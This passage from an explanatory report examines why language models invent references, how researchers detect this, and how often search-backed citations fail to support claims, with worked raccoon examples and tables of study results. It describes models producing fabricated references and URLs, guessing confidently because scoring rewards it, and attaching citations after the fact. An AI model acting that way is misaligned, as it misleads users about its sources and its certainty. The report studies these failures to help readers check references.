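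Search tools outside the model also have trouble finding the source of an answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained a program to find the document behind an answer by comparing the answer with candidate documents. Averaged over nine models and several styles of question, the program scored 52.2 out of 100 for placing the right document in its top ten, compared with 37.3 for the best ordinary search method.

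### What a word-for-word match can show

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, which makes a simpler kind of tracing possible. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of this data for text that also appears in the model's answer. It finds the longest exact matches, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

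The tool helps users check claims. In one example, the model generates the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the user can open a training document with the same wording. There is often a link to the original web page too. The user can then judge whether the page is reliable and whether the words mean the same thing in context.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer, and is not a citation for it. For example, if Tesky's account and the Texas Tech University page were both in the training data, OLMoTrace could show both for the sentence they share about what raccoons eat, but a reader could not tell from the match which one had influenced the answer more. An invented reference could also produce matches, because the name of its journal and common phrases in its title appear in many real documents.

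The tool also misses sources when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up the match, and in longer snippets the true source no longer came first. The tool would have the same problem with an answer that paraphrases Tesky. For most commercial models, outsiders can't run this search because the companies don't publish the training data.

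### Forgetting where one read it

People can also remember a fact after forgetting where they learned it. Most people who know that raccoons raid dustbins could not name the book, programme or neighbour they learned it from. Psychologists call memory of where information came from "source memory".

People also forget where they learned facts, but for a different reason. Someone who has forgotten may later remember the occasion from a clue, such as the book's cover. Ordinary training keeps no separate record of each passage, because the changes from millions of passages add up in the same parameters. A model may know a lot about a famous paper, including its title and authors, but it learned this the same way it learned other facts, and it has no memory of reading the paper.

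Models do better at keeping track of sources within a conversation. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on attributing items to their source, and they were almost always right when tested on one item at a time. Their pattern of errors changed when there was a delay before the question. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) gave a model a document and asked it for the capital of France. The model answered "Paris" and reported that it had used the document if the document supported the answer, or its own knowledge if the document was irrelevant. That distinction is useful, but "my own knowledge" covers everything in the training data and doesn't identify any particular text.

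## Can a model tell that a reference is invented, and why does it give it anyway?

Models often have some information about whether a reference is real. If a model learned a paper well in training, its parameters link the title to the authors, so it should name the same authors each time it is asked. If a user pastes the made-up title "Habitat selection by raccoons in a bottomland hardwood forest" into three new chats and asks who wrote it, the three answers will probably differ. The model has no authors to recall, and many other surnames were about as likely as Harwick and Osterman, the names it first gave.

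### Asking again who wrote it

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested this idea on six models. They compare the method to the way detectives interview witnesses separately and see whether their stories match. For each model, they went through four steps:

1. They asked for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, titles only.
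2. They searched for each title in quotation marks on Bing and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99.
3. In three separate sessions, they asked the model who had written the work.
4. They had the same model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and averaged the estimates.

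Their example is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model credits it to Mark Braverman and three co-authors in one answer, to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another, and to Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in a third. No name appears twice, which suggests that the model isn't recalling a real survey.

The sessions have to be separate because in a single conversation the model can copy its first answer, and the answers would then match even if the paper didn't exist.

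Agrawal and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each title existed. They asked ten times with each of three wordings and used the share of replies containing "yes" as the title's score for that wording. To compare the methods, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen real title would score higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect method would get 1. For GPT-4, comparing authors got 0.878 and the plainest direct question got 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, comparing authors worked better than any of the direct questions. None of the methods worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models.

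GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and its own later answers could have flagged many of them. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that invented references are not entirely a training problem, since the same parameters can help to detect them. A model may still give an invented title partly because it writes the title piece by piece, so it has no complete title to recognise until the title is already in the reply.

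The check can pass an invented reference or fail a real one. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", then credited it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman all three times. They wrote a famous textbook called "Introduction to Operations Research", and the invented title was close enough to it to pass. A real title can fail if the model recognises it but can't recall who wrote it. Erik Fritzell's 1978 paper on prairie raccoons could easily fail this way.

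### Repetition and agreement

A simpler check is to repeat the original request and see which references come back. Naser made every request three times to each of ten models, then compared the titles across runs and across models:

| Where the title appeared | Share verified |
|---|---|
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |
| One of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
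| Two or three of a model's runs | 88.9% |

"Verified" here means a score of at least 80 on Naser's strict count, so the titles that appeared once include many real works with distorted details.

The percentages for repeated titles are probably higher than they would be if the models had given every reference from memory. The audit's totals suggest that they include the prompts in which Naser supplied a list of candidate papers. All the models chose from the same real titles in those prompts, so they could give the same titles without remembering them. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which probably took most of their references from the lists, had 54% of their combined titles in common, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs of models. The two models' shared training could also explain some of this overlap.

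The basic pattern holds without the lists. Xu and colleagues used none in their repeated requests, and real titles still came back more often than invented ones. But some invented titles came back too, so repetition doesn't prove that a paper exists.

Both filters also favour famous work. The verified references in Naser's audit had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in the same fields had 50 to 100. A user who kept only the titles that several models agreed on would get a list of well-known papers. Fritzell's paper might come up once, from one model, and the filter would remove it along with Harwick and Osterman's. For a question about raccoon densities in marshes, the filter might leave no references.

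Naser also looked for signs of invention in the text of the references. A program trained only on features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name scored 0.834 on references from models left out of its training, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Unverified references had slightly fewer authors on average (1.81 against 2.07) and were much less likely to contain "et al." (5% against 22%). These differences may also come partly from the supplied lists, since a model can copy a full set of authors more easily than recall one.

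### Recognising a name

Some of this information is visible inside the model before it answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. They found patterns that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as an athlete's, as one it can recall facts about.

By artificially changing these patterns, Ferrando and colleagues could make a model refuse questions about people and things it knew, or invent details about unfamiliar ones when it would otherwise have refused. They had found the patterns in the base model, the version that exists before training as a chatbot, but the same patterns changed the chatbot's refusals. The researchers suggest that chatbot training puts an existing mechanism to a new use.

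This may explain some invented references. If a model declines to answer mainly when a name is unfamiliar, a request for papers on raccoons may not set off a refusal. Raccoons, the Journal of Wildlife Management and the phrase "bottomland hardwood forest" are all familiar, and only their combination is new. Hillier and Lieberman's supposed second book also fits this explanation, since their names were familiar to GPT-4 and the title nearly so, but there was no such book to recall. However, the experiments on names don't show that references work the same way.

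### A test in which models did worse than chance

The results so far suggest that a user could simply ask the model whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues tried this with the 13 models from their audit, and the results were very poor. They took 100 references from published papers, 50 valid and 50 invalid, and gave them to each model one at a time. The model had to decide whether the title, authors, year and venue together matched a real publication. Search and step-by-step reasoning were switched on. On average, the models were right 38% of the time:

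| Model | Correct on valid references | Correct on invalid references | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 12% | 100% | 112% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 62% | 32% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 56% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32% | 38% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 30% | 54% |
| Average of all 13 | 30% | 46% | 76% |

The last column shows why these results need explaining. If a model's verdicts are unrelated to whether the references are real, its scores on the valid and invalid references add up to about 100%. A model that always answered "real" would get 100% and 0%, and one that answered "real" at random 30% of the time would get about 30% and 70%. Only ERNIE had a higher total, and it did so by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

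A sum well below 100% means that the model's verdicts tended to be wrong, or that it often gave no verdict. If Claude had given a verdict on every reference, a user who believed the opposite each time would have been right 73% of the time. It would be hard for a model to be wrong that consistently by accident.

Replies without a usable verdict could explain much of the shortfall. Every score is out of 50, so Xu and colleagues probably counted these replies as wrong. If about a quarter of the replies had no usable verdict and the rest were random, the two scores would add up to about 75%, close to the average of 76%. But explaining Claude's scores this way would require nearly half of its replies to have no usable verdict, and Claude followed the required output format every time in the main audit. UI-TARS followed it less than half the time there, yet its two scores here add up to 94%. So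 if missing verdicts explain the shortfall, they didn't follow the pattern of formatting errors in the main audit.

The choice of references may also have contributed. In Xu and colleagues' study of published papers, software flagged 2,530 references it couldn't match, and people later found 1,301 of them valid after an extensive search. If the 50 valid references came from that group, they were unusually hard to find. Some of the invalid ones may have looked familiar. One wrong title for a real paper, "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", appeared in 16 of the published papers and had 220 citations on Google Scholar. A model could have learned that title from its training data and reasonably judged it real.

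The two experiments also measured different things. Agrawal and colleagues tested a model on titles it had produced itself, ignored the other details, and combined many replies into a score. That score can separate real titles from invented ones even if the model answers "yes" too readily, because only the ranking matters. Xu and colleagues asked for one verdict on a whole reference, and a wrong year was enough to make the reference invalid. Their result is weak evidence about what the models' parameters contain, but it is a good reason not to rely on asking a model once whether a reference is real.

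### How training produces guesses

A model may give a reference despite having some sign that it is doubtful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that training produces errors and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing.

In one example, they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama 4 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (2001). The chatbots gave three different wrong titles, and none gave the right year. In another test, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three tries.

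The mathematical part of the argument concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Take a mixed pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random plausible errors. The model's probabilities can serve as a sorting rule: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

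error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies in its training text, which ordinary training tends to keep small. For references, |V|/|E| is also tiny, because there are far more plausible false references than real ones. If such a model sorted 15% of the pile wrongly, at least about 30% of the references it wrote would be wrong. A model that can't distinguish real references from plausible false ones will produce false ones, even if every reference in its training text was real.

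The team derives a more specific estimate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. References are similar in that no rule leads from a fact about prairie raccoons to the surname Fritzell. But the estimate doesn't apply directly to references, because it assumes one right answer per question, and many papers could support a claim about raccoon habitat.

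These results don't make invented references inevitable. They apply to models after the first stage of training, and a company can train a model further to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage that answer. Of the ten popular tests they looked at, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

### When a guess pays

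To remove this incentive, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how much a wrong answer will cost. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold chosen by the tester. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). If a model is 80% sure, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 75%, the expected score is 0, the same as for "I don't know". At 60%, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline.

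Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, which is the same as setting t to 0. The expected score for answering is then p, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

The same sums show why a model might fill up a list of references. Suppose it is 90% sure of Lotze and Anderson's real account of the raccoon and 5% sure of each of two made-up papers (the percentages are only for illustration):

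| Reference | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Lotze and Anderson | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Made up: Harwick and Osterman | 0.05 | −2.80 |
| Made up: Delacourt | 0.05 | −2.80 |

Without a penalty, listing all three has the best expected score, 1.00 instead of 0.90. With the penalty, listing all three has an expected score of −5.00, and the model should give only the first.

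*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors, but was slightly less accurate, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would pick the model that guessed more.

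They also tested a remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, judged whether its two answers to each question agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. Agrawal and colleagues did something similar with authors. The remedy reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy because some of the discarded answers were right, so it looked worse under the usual scoring. When the question stated the scoring rule, the models scored higher with the remedy at every penalty for wrong answers. This included a penalty of zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

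Stating the rule was not enough by itself. The models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but without the remedy all four scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. With the 3-point penalty, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions had set 75% as the threshold for answering. The questions were about general facts, not references, but Naser's instruction to cite only papers the model was confident existed didn't prevent invented references either.

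The argument that scoring gives models an incentive to guess is convincing, but it is less clear how many invented references result from that incentive. The ten tests cover tasks such as mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, and a habit of guessing on them would have to carry over to reference lists. The request can also directly push a model to guess, as when Xu and colleagues forbade an empty list.

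### What a model without a source could answer

OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer when uncertain.

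When a user asks for both a fact and its sources, a model can answer part of the request and decline the rest. It may be confident that raccoons live near water, fairly confident of one reference and unable to name another. Refusing the whole request would deprive the user of a correct answer and a useful lead, but if the model listed three papers with equal confidence, the user couldn't tell which one to trust. The model also shouldn't present a reference as the place where it learned the fact, since it has no record of that.

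In the raccoon case, the user wanted three scientific papers. With search off, an honest reply could read:

> Raccoons live mostly in woodland near water and in marshes, and they also do well on farmland and in towns. I'm confident about that, but I'm answering from memory and can't tell you which texts I learned it from. One source I can suggest is "Procyon lotor" by Lotze and Anderson, an account of the species in the series Mammalian Species. I think it came out in 1979, but I haven't looked it up, so you may want to check the details and whether it covers habitat. I can't name two more papers without guessing, so searching Google Scholar for "Procyon lotor habitat" would be a better way to find them.

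## Does web search make the citations reliable?

Web search removes most invented references, because the model can copy a source's details instead of guessing them. It does much less to ensure that the source supports the claim. In tests from 2026, leading models with search usually linked to real pages on the right subject, but the cited pages failed to support anywhere from a quarter to well over half of the claims.

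### From query to link

If the user in the raccoon conversation switches search on and asks again, the chatbot goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a search query, such as "raccoon habitat".
2. A search engine returns a list of pages, each with a title, an address and some text. The list might include Tesky's account, the Texas Tech University page and Animal Diversity Web.
3. The model writes its answer with this text in view.
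4. The model, or the software around it, attaches an address to each claim.

Errors can enter at every step, and the search itself may miss the best pages. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested six models with search tools on news questions and found that the models were weakest at finding relevant reports.

The model can also misread a page. Animal Diversity Web's figure of up to 69 raccoons per square kilometre is for suburbs. If the model cited that page for the same density in marshes, the link would work and the page would be on the right topic, but it would contradict the claim.

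In some systems, the software numbers the retrieved pages, the model writes only a number, and the software turns that number into a link. In others, the model writes out the address itself, one piece at a time, and can produce one that follows a website's usual pattern but leads nowhere, much as it produces a plausible volume number. The model may also have written the claim from memory and attached whichever page seemed to match.

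### Addresses that lead nowhere

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked the web addresses in reports that ten systems wrote on 100 research questions. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, and the other eight were ordinary models with search.

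A program requested each address. If the page didn't load, the program checked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The address counted as dead if there was a saved copy, meaning the page had once existed, and as invented if there wasn't.

| System | Addresses | Did not load | Dead | Counted as invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
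| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

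The paper reports 53,090 addresses in total, but only 23,269 came from these ten systems. The rest probably came from the 13 other systems in the same collection of reports, which the team left out of the analysis.

The split between dead and invented addresses is a clue to how each system cites. OpenAI's four ordinary models had about 110 failed addresses in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Links copied from search results should include a few old pages that have since disappeared, so Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch suspect that some of these models' addresses didn't come from the results. For OpenAI's deep research agent, about two thirds of the failures were dead pages, which suggests that it found those pages through a real search.

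Together, the two deep research agents invented a larger share of their addresses than the ordinary models did (10.7% against 4.8%). But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight ordinary models, including all four of OpenAI's own. The combined figure therefore reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research in general. However, both agents had more addresses that failed to load than any ordinary model.

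### What a missing archive copy proves

If the Wayback Machine has no copy of a page, that is good evidence that the address is invented, but not proof, because the archive has missed many real pages. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch call their shares of invented addresses lower bounds, but any real page that disappeared before the archive could save it is counted as invented, which raises the share.

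Temporary links could raise it too. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) left out Gemini with search because their checking program could not open the links Gemini returned. If some of the Gemini addresses in the table were temporary links to real pages, they would have looked invented once they expired.

Other errors have the opposite effect and can cause the program to miss invented addresses. Some websites show a general page for any address they don't recognise, so an invented address can appear to load. Academic publishers often block automatic checks, and the program did not count blocked addresses as failures. The percentages are therefore estimates that could be too high or too low.

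The team also collected 168,021 addresses from three newer models on questions in 32 academic fields. Of these, 8.2% did not load, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. But the addresses came from the search tools' output, not the models' written answers, so the 8.2% mostly measures broken links in the search results. Even a model that copied every address perfectly would cite some pages that no longer load.

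### Letting the model check its links

A broken link is easy for software to detect. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch wrote a small program, urlhealth, that requests an address and, if the page is missing, looks for an archived copy. They let three models use it to check and replace their own links on 435 questions:

| Model | Did not load, before | Did not load, after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
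| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The "before" addresses seem to come from the search tools' output, while the "after" addresses are those the models cited. GPT-5.1 went from about 46 addresses per question to 11, so some of the improvement may come from citing fewer pages. Another table in the paper lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented even with the tool. That table's percentages cover every address the model proposed, so they may include some it later dropped.

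The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses. The team opened 600 unclassified addresses from the earlier collection in an ordinary browser. About 32% showed a real page, 11% were dead, and 57% showed a paywall or a block. A block proves that the website exists, but it may appear even when the article doesn't exist.

GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, gained less from the same tool. It often repeated addresses that the tool had shown to be broken, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still didn't work. For every model, the tool tests only whether a page loads, not whether the page supports the claim, so it would pass the Animal Diversity Web citation for 69 raccoons per square kilometre of marsh.

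### The right paper with the wrong details

A model can also find the right paper through search and still write an incorrect reference to it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for full references in BibTeX, a format that stores each detail in a labelled field. The models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, could search the web and did so for 97.4% of the papers. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field.

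The most common error was leaving a field out (10.1% of all fields), while 1.8% of fields contained invented details. Accuracy depended heavily on the paper:

| Papers | Fields correct | Page numbers correct | Fully correct references, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 43–50% |
| New, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% | 23–39% |

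Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still rely heavily on memory. They say models often find the right paper and then reconstruct its details instead of copying them, though they acknowledge that they can't observe this directly.

Memory can't explain the whole gap, though. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the citation fields right for artificial intelligence papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. Its reported knowledge cutoff is October 2024, so it shouldn't have remembered either group. Search engines and databases probably hadn't indexed many of the newest papers yet.

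The most effective remedy was to have a program fetch each paper's record from a database and have the model correct its reference against that record. This raised the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search the web and call the database themselves in a single step, they introduced errors into 4.8% of those fields.

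That comparison gives the separate correction step an advantage, because the program apparently looked up each paper by the web address or DOI in the test data. A user who knows only that Fritzell wrote something about prairie raccoons would have to find the identifier first.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues tested separately whether the cited sources existed and whether they supported the claims. They prepared 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and told the models to cite a source for each factual claim. Another model then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation.

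The team used 100 of the opening questions for every subject except programming. A checking program took up to five claims from each answer, looked for the cited source and read its full text, including PDFs where it could. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or if the source did not contain what the model had written. The program's verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched the joint verdicts of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

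Search lowered the average failure rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. These averages include the programming questions, where the program looked for invented software packages and functions instead of checking citations. On the other three subjects, the average fell from 71.5% to 30.6% for Claude and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed slightly more often with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%).

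For the research questions, the paper also reports why the claims failed. Suppose H is the share of claims that failed for any reason and R is the share with a bad reference. Among the claims with a sound reference, the share that the source did not support is then

(H − R) ÷ (1 − R)

For Claude with search, this is (0.296 − 0.070) ÷ (1 − 0.070), or about 24%. The last column of the table gives the result for each setting:

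| Model | Bad reference | Content not in the source | Unsupported despite a sound reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |

Search made both models' references much better, but the sources still didn't support about half of GPT-5.2's claims that had a sound reference. One claim in the paper correctly cites SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, but describes it as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the SimpleQA paper requires answers that don't change over time.

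The type of source may explain part of the difference between the two models. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often available mainly as PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results. A model may therefore support its claims about raccoons better by citing Animal Diversity Web than by citing a field study it has seen only in summary, though this is little help to a user who asked for scientific papers.

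Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a similar gap in the reports of 14 models with search. Their software matched each link to the sentences it appeared to cover, then tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether the page supported the facts. Another language model judged the last two. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
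|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The scoring may be somewhat harsh, because the software applied a link at the end of a passage to all the earlier sentences without links, even if it was meant only for the last one. This comparison also probably used 30 questions rather than the 130 mentioned in the paper, since every model's success rate at producing a cited report is a multiple of one thirtieth.

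Onweller and colleagues found that two models' citations were less likely to support their claims when the models could make more tool calls, such as searches, per report. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 calls, the share of claims that the cited sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

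The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. Longer searches may also lead to longer reports with more detailed claims, which are harder to support. In either case, a long list of working links does not mean that a report is well supported.

### Medicine and law

Earlier tests in medicine and law found the same problem. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, a system that splits a medical answer into statements and checks each one against the sources cited. Its developers tested five models on 1,200 questions, and four often gave invalid links. GPT-4 with search did not, but its sources failed to support up to 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers had at least one unsupported statement.

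In one answer, the model wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but the source it cited concluded the opposite. In another, it recommended a starting dose for one type of defibrillator and cited a source that mentioned only a different type. The wording of the questions also affected how well sources supported the answers. For questions based on a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice, only 30% of GPT-4's answers were fully supported.

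Legal research tools search a controlled collection of cases, statutes and commentary instead of the open web. LexisNexis advertised its tool as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked that tool, two Thomson Reuters tools and GPT-4 more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but still did so in 17% to 33% of their answers.

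One answer from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool cited the federal bankruptcy rules for a statement they do not contain. In a trial run before the main test, the LexisNexis tool relied on the legal standard from *Casey*, an abortion case that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. *Casey* exists and did set out that standard, so checking only whether the source exists and supports the claim would have missed the error.

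*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, makes a similar distinction. Besides existing and supporting the claim, a source has to suit the reader's purpose, which depends on its date, the kind of study and the people it covers. For example, a raccoon count from the 1970s could support a claim about density and still be useless for managing a city's raccoons today.

Magesh and colleagues explain why retrieval is hard in law. Most search systems look for similar text, but similar passages may apply in different places or years, or under different conditions. There may also be no document that settles the question. And a model may have learned a general rule from so many texts that it follows the rule even when the retrieved document contains an exception.

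### Sources added after the answer

A model can retrieve the right page and still answer from memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation "correct" if the cited document supports the statement, and "faithful" only if the document also helped cause the model to write it.

Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for sources to attach, so the citations don't show where the answer came from. Others write the answer and its citations together, but the model may still produce a fact from its training data and then search the documents for matching words. Wallat and colleagues call this "post-rationalization".

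They tested for it with Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. After the model had answered a question, they took a short phrase that it had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin". They pasted the phrase onto the end of another document, where it said nothing useful, and asked the question again. In the cases where the phrase came up again in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it

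- 12% of the time if the document was a random one,
- 57% if the document was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and
- 55% if the model had cited the document for something else.

The paper's summary describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. But the figure comes from one model and from documents that the researchers had altered to induce this, so it doesn't show that models add 57% of their ordinary citations after writing the answer. It also doesn't prove that the answers came from memory, because the model could have taken a fact from the right document and then matched the phrase too loosely when it added citations.

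For most readers, the loose matching between claims and cited pages matters more than where the claims came from. A model that has written "raccoons live near water" could cite a page on protecting dustbins because the page contains the words "raccoons" and "water".

### When search made no difference

Xu and colleagues found that turning on search and step-by-step reasoning together did not consistently reduce the share of invalid references. For GPT-5, the share rose from 42.54% to about 59%, assuming both halves of the test produced equal numbers of references. But Fan and colleagues found that search cut GPT-5.2's share of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%.

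Fan and colleagues asked for a source for each claim, so a model could cite any suitable page it had found. But Xu and colleagues asked for up to 30 papers at a time. A single search may not return that many, and the model can fill in the rest from memory.

A model with a search tool may still write references from memory. GPT-5 probably did so for many of its titles even with search on, because 59% of them were invalid, which is hard to explain if it copied them from real search results. Search should therefore help a good deal with the references when a user asks where raccoons live, but it may help much less when a user asks for 20 papers on raccoon densities in marshes.

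### Citing only what the model was given

A stricter design prevents invented sources by letting the model cite only documents the software supplies. The software numbers the passages, the model cites by number, and the software rejects any number that isn't on the list. OpenScholar, a system for scientific questions, similarly bases its answers on passages from a store of open-access papers. Anthropic's Citations feature for developers returns structured references to exact positions in the supplied documents, according to Onweller and colleagues.

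If the software builds every link itself, the cited document must exist in the collection, and a pointer to an exact passage shows the reader where to look, but the passage may not support the claim. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch describe a 2023 benchmark by Tianyu Gao and colleagues in which even the best models lacked complete support half the time on one set of questions. Training can improve citation quality. A fairly small model trained on examples with a citation for each sentence scored 72.0 out of 100 on this measure, compared with 65.6 for the much larger GPT-4o.

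Another approach is to make the model quote its evidence. The same paper describes GopherCite, a 2022 system trained to back its answers with word-for-word quotations from retrieved documents. On one set of questions, 80% of its answers were plausible and supported by the quotation. Its developers warned that a claim supported by a quotation can still be false.

The references can also repeat errors in the collection's records. A model that exactly copied Animal Diversity Web's listing of Tesky's account would repeat the listing's apparently wrong author and year. If a page on the list cited the made-up paper by Harwick and Osterman, the model could mention that paper in its answer while correctly citing the page.

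A closed collection also limits what the system can answer. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which answers from the company's own legal guides, either declined to answer or failed to back its claims with a proper citation on more than 60% of the questions from Magesh and colleagues. If the collection held Tesky's account but nothing on marsh densities since 2020, the best answer to a question about those densities would be that the supplied documents don't cover them.

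## How can a reader check a reference?

Anyone can check a reference with free tools, without knowing how the chatbot produced it. This order puts the quickest checks first:

1. Open the DOI and compare the title on the page with the title in the reference.
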